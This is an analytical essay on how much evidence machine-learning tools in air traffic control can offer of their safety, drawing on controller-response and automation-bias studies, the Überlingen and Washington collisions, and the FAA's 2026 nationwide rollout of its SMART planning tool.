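Air traffic organisations could share their records. If 10,000 positions used the same tool, 300 million hours of use would accumulate in 3.4 years. This assumes that every position runs the same version, that someone notices and reports every failure, and that the tool's performance in one sector is evidence of how it will perform in another.

The last assumption is the weakest. Suppose ten of 1,000 positions handle an unusual layout of routes. When all the positions have run for a total of 300 million hours without failure, those ten have run for only 3 million, which supports a failure rate below one in a million hours for that layout. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that researchers have no accepted way to measure how similar two uses are.

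Pooled records can also look excellent until something unusual happens. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of 3 minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The NATS flight-plan software had processed over 15 million plans before it shut down in 2023. Even if none of those plans had caused such a shutdown, the record would have supported only the claim that shutdowns occur less than about once in 5 million plans. At its busy-time rate, the system would handle that many in less than a year.

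Operating hours are most informative if the tool is really separating aircraft, but then passengers face an unknown risk while the evidence accumulates. Having controllers check every recommendation lowers the risk, but it also makes the record less informative, because their changes hide some of the tool's mistakes.

Pooling is much more practical for planning tools, which can tolerate more errors. A trial at a hundred positions could show in under two weeks that a tool's serious errors occur less than once in 10,000 hours, if somebody could recognise those errors and traffic during the trial was typical.

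### Comparing the tool with human controllers

Perhaps the most appealing reply is that a tool only needs to be better than people. After a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* asked whether AI working alongside controllers could have prevented the crash. Tower controllers had seen warnings at least 20 seconds before the collision and tried to alert both aircraft.

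This reply is right that a tool should not have to be perfect. But comparing tools with controllers only on accidents is unfair, because it selects cases in which people failed and ignores the many conflicts they resolved. A tool might have prevented this collision but caused another that controllers would have avoided.

Controllers, supported by alerts and airborne equipment, already keep collisions extremely rare, so even a tool that only has to match this collision rate needs an enormous test. Littlewood and Strigini give robotic surgery as a case where a moderately dependable machine could reduce risk, because human surgeons are known to fail fairly often. They are more sceptical about replacing part of a system that already meets a strict safety target.

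Comparing rates of milder failures is more feasible. Suppose controllers in certain sectors lose separation once every 10,000 hours, and developers think a tool would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 450,000 hours with the tool and the same without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 100 positions in each group, staffed day and night, that would take about six months.

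Such a trial would be good evidence about losses of separation. To treat it as evidence about collisions, researchers would have to assume that the tool reduces severe failures roughly as much as mild ones. But a learned tool could prevent many small infringements and occasionally turn one jet into another's path, and the trial would probably be too short to reveal this.

For a tool that only advises, the trial also has to compare controllers who use it with controllers who do not. The tool's error rate alone is not enough, because controllers may catch its mistakes, or may come to depend on it and miss conflicts they would once have spotted. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that an alarm's effect on safety depends on missed and false warnings, the display and the operators' training.

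## Whether a controller can catch a wrong recommendation in time

Several arguments for learned tools rely on a person who can refuse bad advice. EASA's process allows a less strict assurance level if controllers would catch most of a tool's mistakes, ASTM lets a person act as the fallback, and IFATCA wants learned tools only to support controllers' decisions. All three positions depend on how often a controller spots wrong advice and replaces it before it does harm.

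To catch a wrong recommendation, a controller has to notice it, judge it against their own picture of the traffic, think of a better instruction and get that instruction to the pilot in time.

### How long checking takes

*Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992), an FAA study, timed most of these steps. It tested a program that added one suggested manoeuvre to each conflict alert. Eight fully qualified controllers from the Fort Worth centre each worked alone in simulations of their own sectors, for about 68 hours in total. The traffic was deliberately heavy, with about 20 alerts an hour. The controllers read each suggestion aloud and said whether it was acceptable.

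The researchers combined these times with recordings of real radio calls, which showed how long it takes to send an instruction and hear the pilot confirm it.

| | Average | 90% took no longer than | 95% took no longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, read and accept the suggestion | 18 seconds | 27 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Send it and hear the pilot confirm | 11 seconds | 17 seconds | 22.5 seconds |
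| Both together | 29 seconds | 41 seconds | 49 seconds |

In the earlier example of two jets flying head-on, the controller and pilot had about 33 seconds to start a 30-degree turn. An average check and radio call would leave 4 seconds to spare, but the two together would take too long at least one time in ten. A descent could start nearly 40 seconds later than the turn, so it would usually still work.

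These times cover only suggestions that the controllers accepted. Rejecting one should take longer, because the controller still has to find another manoeuvre. If that takes 10 seconds, the average total rises to 39 seconds and the turn comes too late.

Hurrying may not help much. In an earlier test of the same program, controllers took 13 seconds on average but misread about 16% of the suggestions. In the second test, they took 18 seconds and misread 2%. Cardosi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a clearer display in the second test and partly to the usual trade-off between speed and accuracy.

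Controllers also missed or ignored many alerts. They had instructions to comment on every one but did not mention 371 of the 1,411. Some may have noticed an alert and been too busy to speak.

The controllers rejected 65 of the 258 suggestions they evaluated, mostly because they thought a turn was too small or would cause a conflict with another aircraft. The study recorded their opinions but not whether each manoeuvre would have worked, so it does not show how many bad suggestions they accepted.

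Afterwards, six of the eight said they would not use the program as it was because it was not reliable enough. Another ruled out ever using it because reading a list would mean looking away from the conflict. Some objected that in a crisis, the time spent evaluating a suggestion would be better spent thinking of a solution.

### Why people stop checking a tool that works

The Fort Worth controllers had little reason to trust their program, which offered no manoeuvre for more than half of the alerts. Controllers may trust a better tool too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. It can lead a controller to follow wrong advice, or to miss a conflict because the tool did not flag it. Complacency, a closely related problem, is monitoring an automated system too little because it has worked well so far.

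Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people divide their attention. They found both in experts and beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Later experiments help explain why instructions have so little effect. Suppose a tool recommends a left turn that would take a jet towards another aircraft. One controller may never look to the left. Another may see the aircraft and assume the tool's recommendation accounts for it. A third may look at the aircraft without recognising the conflict. A rule telling controllers to look before accepting would help only the first controller.

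Checking less can also be a sensible use of limited time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people's attention to information depends on how much they expect to gain from it and how much effort it takes to get. If a tool gives hazardous advice once in 10,000 hours, a controller who uses it for 1,500 hours a year will see such advice about once in seven years. Nearly all of the controller's checks will take time and find nothing dangerous.

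Improving a tool therefore improves safety less than the drop in its error rate suggests. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, but controllers become twice as likely to miss each one, the number that controllers miss falls to a fifth of what it was instead of a tenth.

### Experiments with professional controllers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a tool that helped experienced controllers detect conflicts. The simulated traffic followed a proposed system called free flight, in which pilots share responsibility for separation. When the tool was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers working without it.

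This is good evidence that a faulty tool can leave a professional worse off than no tool. But it concerns one simulated conflict, so it does not give a rate that a safety assessor could use.

The kind of mistake probably matters too. In *Separation Management*, an FAA review, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated effects from an experiment by Rovira and Parasuraman with certified controllers. A tool that raised no false alarms but missed a third of conflicts made almost no difference to performance (0.07 standard deviations). A tool that caught every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts improved performance by about half a standard deviation. A false alarm directs the controller to two aircraft, and a quick look may show that they are safe, but the controller has to find a missed conflict without a prompt.

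Records from real operations support the idea that controllers can cope with false alarms. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 conflict alerts from US en-route centres and found that 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. It found no evidence that centres with more false alarms had more missed or late responses to true alerts, a pattern that would be expected if false alarms taught controllers to ignore alerts. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

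That last finding is reassuring, but it also limits how far the study applies to recommendations, because these controllers were watching the traffic themselves and had usually seen the problem coming. A controller who has come to depend on a tool to find and solve conflicts may not understand the traffic as well when the tool goes wrong. Even in these records, when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alert but were less likely to act on it.

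The result may also not hold where almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, a far higher rate than any in the American study.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which the tools were made to fail. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 20 professional controllers in France and could use the data from 17. Each controller handled more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at a time. They worked for eight minutes with several automated aids, including one that resolved conflicts with small speed changes, then for eight minutes without the aids, and for eight more with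 faulty ones. In the last phase, the display sometimes marked aircraft as managed when the tool had not resolved their conflict.

The controllers in this study saw reassuring messages that were false, which is close to the situation that matters most for learned tools. But the researchers were studying mental states, and their measure of performance combined an expert's ratings, the controllers' self-ratings, and how fast the controllers answered a pop-up question. It does not show what share of the false messages the controllers caught.

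### Experiments with students and other volunteers

People become more careful after a tool fails once, so each participant can be surprised only once. Studying a tool's first failure therefore takes many participants, which makes it easier to do with students, because researchers can recruit far more of them than controllers.

In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated air traffic control task to 192 people, who do not seem to have been professional controllers. Some had a tool that highlighted possible conflicts for them to resolve, others had a tool that resolved conflicts by itself, and some had both. The automation failed once for each person.

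The table compares three groups with people who had only the resolving tool when it failed.

| Tools provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the resolving tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

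When the highlighting still worked, people also noticed the resolving tool's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. In a conflict where a turn must start within 33 seconds, that difference could easily determine whether the controller catches the failure in time.

These results matter for the guarded designs that run a conventional conflict detector beside a learned tool. The detector helps the controller if it keeps working when the learned tool fails. If both miss the same conflict, the controller may be less likely to find it than without a detector, because they were relying on the detector to show them where to look.

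Older research found that people usually handle failures better when the automation does less of the job. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) supports this. Its participants were faster to resolve conflicts that the automation missed if they had been using the less automated tool. But Bowden and colleagues' results in the larger table above complicate the finding, because people missed the most failures with the tool that only highlighted conflicts. People may therefore fail to notice a tool's omissions even when it only points things out, as a Level 1A tool does on EASA's scale.

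Professionals would probably do better than these volunteers. In a similar task, people who were better at judging conflicts by hand stepped in faster and more accurately when automation failed, although much of the difference between people remained unexplained. This result also supports the Fort Worth controllers' worry that regular use of a tool would weaken the skills they need when it fails.

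Very few experiments seem to have directly varied time pressure while people checked automated advice, and the clearest recent one did not involve aircraft. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person relied more on automated advice when they had to hurry. The paper also cites earlier work in which people matched faces with about 60% accuracy after seeing them for a fifth of a second and nearly 90% after two seconds.

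It is reasonable to expect a similar effect in air traffic control, since a controller with less time has less chance to form an independent judgement. The size of the effect could be very different, because matching faces is a single decision about two pictures, while a controller has usually followed the aircraft for several minutes before a conflict becomes urgent.

### Whether explanations help

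If controllers accept wrong advice because they cannot see what is wrong with it, an explanation might help. But at four words a second, a 16-word explanation takes four seconds to read, which is all the spare time in the head-on example.

The MAHALO project, part of the European air traffic research programme SESAR, tested explanations on professional controllers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom produced usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn for each conflict.

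The recommendations came in three formats. The simplest showed only a line for the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe headings and speeds, and the fullest added a short text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. The advice itself also varied. Some of it imitated the individual controller's solutions, some imitated the group's, and some came from a reinforcement-learning program designed to avoid losses of separation with the smallest detour.

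The format had no significant overall effect on any measure, including how fast controllers responded and how well they said they understood the advice. If anything, controllers reacted less favourably to advice that came with more information. Westin and colleagues think this was because the explanation made it easy to see when the program was aiming for a different distance from the one the controller preferred. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose preferences were close to the program's typically left its planned distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

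This result is useful because explanations are partly meant to help people disagree with a recommendation. But the researchers did not design the simulations to give controllers unsafe advice, so the results show how explanations affect agreement, not whether they help controllers catch a recommendation for a dangerous turn.

In the Swedish simulations, controllers found advice more acceptable when it imitated their own style. In one of the two scenarios, they also responded faster to it than to advice based on the group. The Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice in one scenario. Controllers may accept a wrong recommendation more quickly if it looks like something they would have done, but the study did not test this.

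Rejecting a recommendation does not prove good judgement either. In an earlier project, researchers showed controllers replays of their own past solutions, disguised as a computer's advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying*, a follow-up study, reports that the controllers rejected this advice in 25% of cases. The Fort Worth controllers rejected the same share of their program's suggestions. A high rejection rate may therefore reflect changing preferences or distrust of computers, as well as mistakes that controllers have caught.

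Explanations have worked better in some other tasks. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people chose between a plan that automation recommended and an alternative. They told good advice from bad more accurately when they were shown more of the reasoning behind it, but not when they were shown the automation's confidence. This fits the known tendency of neural networks to sometimes assign high confidence to wrong answers.

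Another approach is to show controllers the safe options and let them choose. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes a display of this kind that the Maastricht centre introduced in 2024. It marks the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, so a controller who dislikes one option can immediately see others. This saves time on the third step, finding an alternative, which a single recommendation doesn't help with.

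Zou and colleagues' algorithm finds conflict-free routes with several turns in about 3 milliseconds on average, fast enough for controllers to try out ideas without waiting. They have not yet tested it with controllers. Controllers would still need to check what such a display shows, because a wrong position or route would make an unsafe option look safe.

### Imperfect tools can still help

A tool can be worth having without being nearly perfect. Rein and colleagues pooled 34 comparisons, from 12 experiments, of how people performed a task with and without an imperfect automated aid. On average, aids that were right more than about 65% of the time improved performance. In an earlier analysis, the threshold was 70%.

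Only two of the 12 experiments found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group. That is encouraging, but it also makes the threshold very uncertain (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). Only one experiment used certified controllers, and most participants were students or other volunteers doing tasks such as driving or screening baggage.

The threshold also depends on what counts as being right. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of which are in conflict. It finds eight, misses two and raises 12 false alarms, so it is right about 986 pairs, or 98.6%. But 978 of those are pairs it correctly ignored, most of which no controller would have worried about. Leaving out all 978 reduces its score to 8 out of 22, or 36%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with the FAA's own conflict detector. Its score was well above the threshold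 when they counted a large number of correctly ignored pairs, and below the bottom of the confidence interval when they counted none.

Better average performance may be all that matters for a planning tool, but assessors of a tool that separates aircraft also need to know what happens in the rare cases where it gives dangerous advice.

Directly measuring how often controllers miss wrong recommendations would take an unusually large experiment. To show that they miss fewer than one in 100, researchers would need to present about 300 wrong recommendations, and controllers would have to catch them all. If each controller can be surprised only once, the experiment would need about 300 controllers. If the MAHALO researchers had planted one dangerous recommendation for each of their 34 controllers, and all 34 had caught it, the result would have ruled out only miss rates above about 8%.

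### Überlingen, 2002

Two collisions, neither involving a learned tool, show how these difficulties can combine outside a simulator. In the first, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident investigator, the BFU, published its findings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

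A Swiss controller was handling the traffic alone. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from the display, and nobody in the control room noticed the audible one. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that the controller first told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance equipment signalled the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's followed the equipment, so both aircraft descended.

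The controller had little chance of discovering the contradiction. According to Flight International, he told the Tupolev's crew 30 seconds before the collision that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. The Boeing's crew did not report that they were descending on their equipment's instructions until 13 seconds before the collision, according to Swissinfo.

Going by the times in the Fort Worth study, if a tool had first shown its advice 43 seconds before the collision, an average check and radio call would have left only about 14 seconds to manoeuvre. At 2,000 feet a minute, an aircraft descends less than 500 feet in that time.

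The Überlingen collision is evidence that people need to know in advance which advice takes priority, since they may not have time to work it out. It is a poor example of automation bias, because the automated advice was right and the Tupolev's crew did not follow it. The BFU criticised ambiguity in the international rules on priority, as well as the Swiss air traffic company's safety management (*Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). Pilots must now normally follow the automated advice. A tool that recommends turns or descents to controllers at the last moment would need an equally clear rule, or it could create the same contradiction.

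### Washington, 2025

The conflict alert worked in the January 2025 collision between a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. In *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists the controller's workload among many safety problems, including the design of the helicopter routes and gaps in the aircraft's own collision-avoidance equipment.

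One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, usually the work of two positions. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by the NTSB's lead investigator on human performance in the tower. Traffic became manageable again, then increased about 90 seconds before the collision.

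The helicopter's crew had accepted responsibility for seeing and avoiding the airliner. This arrangement had worked many times before, so the controller expected it to work again. Wilson notes that such an expectation makes it harder to notice when something goes wrong. A reliable tool can have the same effect, although here the controller was relying on pilots.

The conflict alert used both sound and a visual signal, but neither changed with the severity of the conflict. Alerts were common at the airport, and the NTSB was concerned that controllers had become desensitised to them. Investigators said the controller did not warn the airliner about the helicopter or give the helicopter the correct safety alert (The Washington Times, 2026).

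Wickens and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that false alarms made controllers slower to respond, but they studied en-route centres, where aircraft are usually miles apart. Near a busy airport, aircraft whose pilots can see each other routinely pass close enough to trigger an alert, so a true warning is harder to tell from a routine one. A single accident also cannot show how much desensitisation contributed, and in this one the controller was busy, it was dark, and part of a radio message to the helicopter was blocked.

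The accident shows that an alert can appear in time and still not change what a controller believes. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make the severity of a conflict more obvious so that controllers could interpret alerts more easily and respond faster. Designers of machine-learning tools could likewise make urgent recommendations look different from routine ones. This would work only if the tool identified urgent recommendations correctly, and a network that is wrong about a conflict may also be wrong about its urgency.

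## What was shown before the FAA's SMART tool went nationwide

The FAA's newest planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), went into use around Washington in September 2026 and across the country in November. Its advice is much easier to check than that of a tool that recommends turns, because people have hours to review it rather than seconds as two jets approach each other. The FAA can also compare its forecasts with real traffic the same day. If any machine-learning tool in air traffic control can meet a reasonable standard of evidence, SMART should be able to.

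### What SMART does

SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will develop. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The recommendations then go to individual control facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them.

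Suppose forecasters expect storms west of Washington at 5 pm. At noon, SMART might predict that one sector will get more flights than its controllers can handle, and suggest that some leave later or fly further south. If the managers agree, those flights get new times or routes, mostly before take-off. Controllers still have to keep aircraft separated.

SMART is part of a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will become the command centre's main software. FMDS estimates traffic and capacity, and SMART uses those estimates to coordinate schedules and routes. The FAA said in its contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), that the two would help it find and reduce delays days, weeks or even months ahead. Daleo reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the first demonstration was to cover en-route airspace at 24,000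 feet and above.

The FAA also says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". In context, the agency seems to mean clashes between schedules and capacity, such as too many flights due at one airport at once, rather than aircraft on converging paths.

Much less is public about the models inside SMART. Daleo reports that it uses AI to improve trajectory predictions, and Shepardson (2026) writes in the Reuters report *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that it uses predictive analytics. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, called it essentially "dumb AI". These descriptions suggest that SMART uses machine learning to make forecasts, perhaps with a conventional program that searches for better schedules. But the FAA does not seem to have published the types of model, the training data or the error rates, and in October lawmakers were still asking which models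 SMART uses.

Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the manufacturer, Air Space Intelligence, describes the technology as commercially proven at major airlines. That experience is relevant, but airlines use the technology for a different job. When one airline moves a few flights into quiet airspace, the airspace usually stays quiet. The FAA can move flights from every airline, and if it sends many of them the same way, it creates the congestion it was trying to avoid. An airline's results would not show whether SMART handles this problem well.

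### From contract to nationwide use in under five months

The FAA announced the contract, worth $875 million over 12 years according to Shepardson, on 22 June 2026. It said then that development of the two systems was beginning, and SMART went into use 91 days later. Some of the work must have started earlier, since Daleo reported that the FAA was already on track for a September launch before it had chosen the company.

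Airlines were supportive in June, when the chief executive of their trade group, Airlines for America, said they were coordinating closely with the FAA. By September, they were confused about the agency's plans. Politico's *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (2026) reported that the FAA's vague description of those plans caused weeks of confusion, which eased only when officials told the airlines to expect a more modest start. Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), a summary of the same report, adds that airlines could not find out whether they were allowed to opt out.

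On 21 September, the FAA began using SMART for the airspace around Washington's three main airports. The initial plan was to use it to reschedule flights after bad weather. In the New York Times report *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*, Kavi and Demirjian (2026) described the Washington rollout as the first step towards nationwide deployment, which they expected by 2028.

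Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation, due to end on 20 December, would come before any wider use. On 10 November, day 50, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en-route centres. The 90-day figure comes from the lawmakers' letter, so the FAA may never have promised to wait, and the 2028 date may refer to the complete system. Still, the agency does not seem to have explained publicly what it learned in the first 50 days that justified going ahead.

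The FAA published some results, saying SMART had helped find new routes for 180 flights, which on average took 10 minutes less and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The total savings were 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. The 180 flights amount to fewer than four a day, at three airports that together handle well over a thousand a day.

These figures are encouraging about efficiency but provide very little evidence of reliability. They don't show how many recommendations SMART made, how many of those managers rejected, or whether moving these flights delayed others. The savings also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem, the rule of three would only show, with 95% confidence, that the problem rate is below about 1.7%. The 50 days were also in autumn, outside the summer thunderstorm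 season and with little winter snow, so they are a poor test of SMART in the weather in which planners would most want help.

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures nationwide because of a telecommunications failure. It ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). This is plausible, and the timing alone is not evidence against it. If the two systems are separate, a crash in SMART should not blank a controller's display, but bad advice from SMART could still reach controllers through the people who act on it.

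### What US rules require

The FAA both regulates aviation and runs American air traffic control, so much of the checking is internal. Its Air Traffic Organization, the branch that employs controllers, must put changes that could affect safety through safety risk management. A team describes the change, lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely their effects are, and decides what to do about them. It records this in a document that the responsible managers sign. If the team finds no hazards, it must record why.

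An obvious hazard for SMART is that a sector receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle. The team would have to judge how often a wrong forecast could cause this and what would happen next. The team might fairly conclude that the risk is low, because managers can hold aircraft on the ground, but it would have to state and justify that conclusion in the document.

The in-service decision is a separate step in the FAA's rules for buying equipment. An official reviews the test results, training and support arrangements before authorising general operational use. The FAA often runs a new system at a first site before making this decision, so the Washington launch may not have required it, but nationwide use is harder to treat as a trial.

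Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House budget office, sets extra requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), the memorandum's list of high-impact uses includes traffic control systems. Agencies must test such tools before deployment, train the people who operate them, and complete an impact assessment with independent review. An agency that decides a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing.

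The FAA could reasonably argue that SMART is not high-impact, because it only recommends schedules, and several people review them. The lawmakers could reply that managers who receive a forecast built from 200 data streams may have no other basis for their decision. In both cases, there should be a document that contains the tests and assessment or explains why they were unnecessary.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan rather than a rule, favours starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to riskier ones. Launching a planning tool in one region fits that approach. The roadmap also distinguishes AI whose behaviour is fixed before use from AI that keeps learning in service, because the second kind can start to behave differently from what its developers tested. The FAA does not seem to have said which kind SMART is.

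| Rule or plan | What it should produce | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety risk management | A signed document on hazards and how the FAA controls them | No document found; lawmakers requested it in October |
| In-service decision | An official's decision, with its date and basis | No announcement found |
| M-25-21 | Tests, impact assessment and training, or written reasons for not needing them | Neither found |
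| AI safety roadmap | No required document | No statement found on whether the models keep learning |
| 90-day evaluation | Measures of success, and results | Flights rerouted, time and fuel saved; no measures of success found |

The last column does not show that the FAA skipped these steps. It may have completed all of them without publishing anything, since safety risk management documents are often internal. But without those documents, nobody outside the agency can tell whether it deployed the tool carefully.

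### Why the FAA considers SMART low-risk

The FAA's best argument is that SMART cannot put two aircraft on a collision course by itself. It works ahead of time, specialists and managers at three levels see its recommendations, and controllers remain responsible for separation. At the launch, Duffy likewise said that SMART "won't manage airspace" but gives people better information (Wilkinson (2026), in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

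The current way of working has risks too. The FAA says weather, airport capacity and other important data are in separate systems, so staff often have to combine them from many screens and spreadsheets. Planners can make forecasting errors too, such as missing a storm because it was on another screen, and nobody publishes validation reports for the spreadsheets. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford and Senator Ted Budd have supported SMART as a way to relieve stress on controllers, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements*.

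Even people who are sceptical about learned tools mostly accept this kind of use. The statistical argument that testing is not enough applies when failures must be extremely rare, and a traffic forecast can be wrong every week without hurting anyone. IFATCA's working group also thought AI was more promising for this than for separating aircraft.

Having several people review each recommendation is a weaker safeguard than it seems, however. The specialists may assume that the local managers will catch anything impractical, while the managers may assume that the specialists have already checked the forecast. Planners can also trust the tool too much, a tendency called automation bias, even when they have hours to decide. And a manager who sees only one sector's traffic cannot easily verify a prediction based on the whole country's.

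### What lawmakers, airlines and staff want to see

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district is close to Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. By 2 October, he had said "a good conversation" with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, he and more than two dozen other lawmakers still asked the FAA to pause SMART.

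In their letter of 9 October, they said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. They asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all, which would leave little time for training. They also asked whether controllers could override a recommendation that their managers had accepted, and whether anyone records these overrides. NATCA, the controllers' union, had already said it took no part in the design or testing.

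A controller who knows that a proposed route crosses a busy arrival stream needs to tell someone before the flights depart. A log of the recommendations that controllers override would also be some of the best available evidence about SMART's mistakes.

On 13 October, twenty-three Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety risk management for SMART, identify the measures the FAA uses to judge performance, and assess the deployment strategy. That strategy includes staff in control towers and airlines' operations centres, according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026).

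The committee members also warned that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination usually refers to language models inventing plausible text, and there seems to be no public evidence that SMART uses a language model to make its recommendations. The worry is still reasonable, because a forecasting model can assign high confidence to a wrong forecast, but the word makes SMART sound more like a chatbot than it probably is.

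The lawmakers had asked for answers by 19 October. Ryan points out that the FAA's announcement of 10 November did not address their questions about testing and training. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, saying they had still received no substantive information that the FAA had properly validated SMART before the expansion. They asked what data it had used and how air traffic control would keep operating if SMART failed, and wanted a reply by 30 November. By early December, neither a reply from the FAA nor a decision by the GAO on the audit seems to have become public.

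The November letter also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. These reports are unproven, but if they are true, the retaliation would weaken the evidence from SMART's use as well as harm the employees. The FAA depends on its staff to report bad recommendations, and if they are afraid to, a lack of complaints doesn't show that the recommendations are good.

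Nearly all of this criticism comes from Democrats, about a project that a Republican administration has promoted heavily, and some of it is overstated. For example, the lawmakers called SMART "untested" when they could know only that they had not seen the tests. But most of their requests are modest, largely for documents that the government should already have produced under its own rules. If SMART is as low-risk as the FAA says, its safety document should be short and easy to release.

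### How planning advice can create time pressure later

Flow management determines how many aircraft a controller must separate at once. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) questioned Bedford about one source of trouble, airlines scheduling flights in bunches shortly before and after the hour. Bedford called current traffic management chaotic and presented SMART as an improvement.

Suppose 30 flights an hour cross a sector, and each takes 12 minutes. If they arrive evenly, about six are in the sector at any time, making 15 pairs that a controller has to keep apart. If all 30 arrive within 20 minutes, there are 18 at once and 153 pairs. Most of those pairs will never come near each other, but the controller has to find the few that will, with less time for each. Smoothing out such a peak would probably help safety more than many conflict-detection tools, but a tool that predicted only the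 hourly total correctly would miss the peak.

Forecasting errors are easiest to fix while aircraft are still on the ground. If SMART reroutes ten flights south hours ahead to avoid a storm, and the storm moves south too, managers can hold the flights that have not left. Controllers must turn or hold the rest in the air, perhaps all at once, near weather that other aircraft are also avoiding.

The FAA has established ways to limit the damage. Bedford told the House that when staffing is short, facilities reduce traffic, increase the spacing between aircraft on the same route, or delay and stop departures. At least one facility reaches such a staffing limit nearly every day, and more than 80 did in one day during the 2025 government shutdown. An overloaded sector should therefore lead to delays far more often than to danger. But with nationwide use, one wrong forecast could now affect several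 centres at once, and a sector short of capacity often relies on its neighbours to take some of its traffic.

Better forecasts could lead to more overloads, depending on how managers use them. In an invented example, a sector can handle 18 aircraft at once. Managers plan for 14, and the actual number varies around that plan with a standard deviation of 2.5, so the sector exceeds its limit about one time in 18. If SMART cuts the standard deviation to 1.5 and managers still plan for 14, overloads fall to about one time in 260. If managers use the better forecast to plan for 16, overloads rise to about one time in 11.

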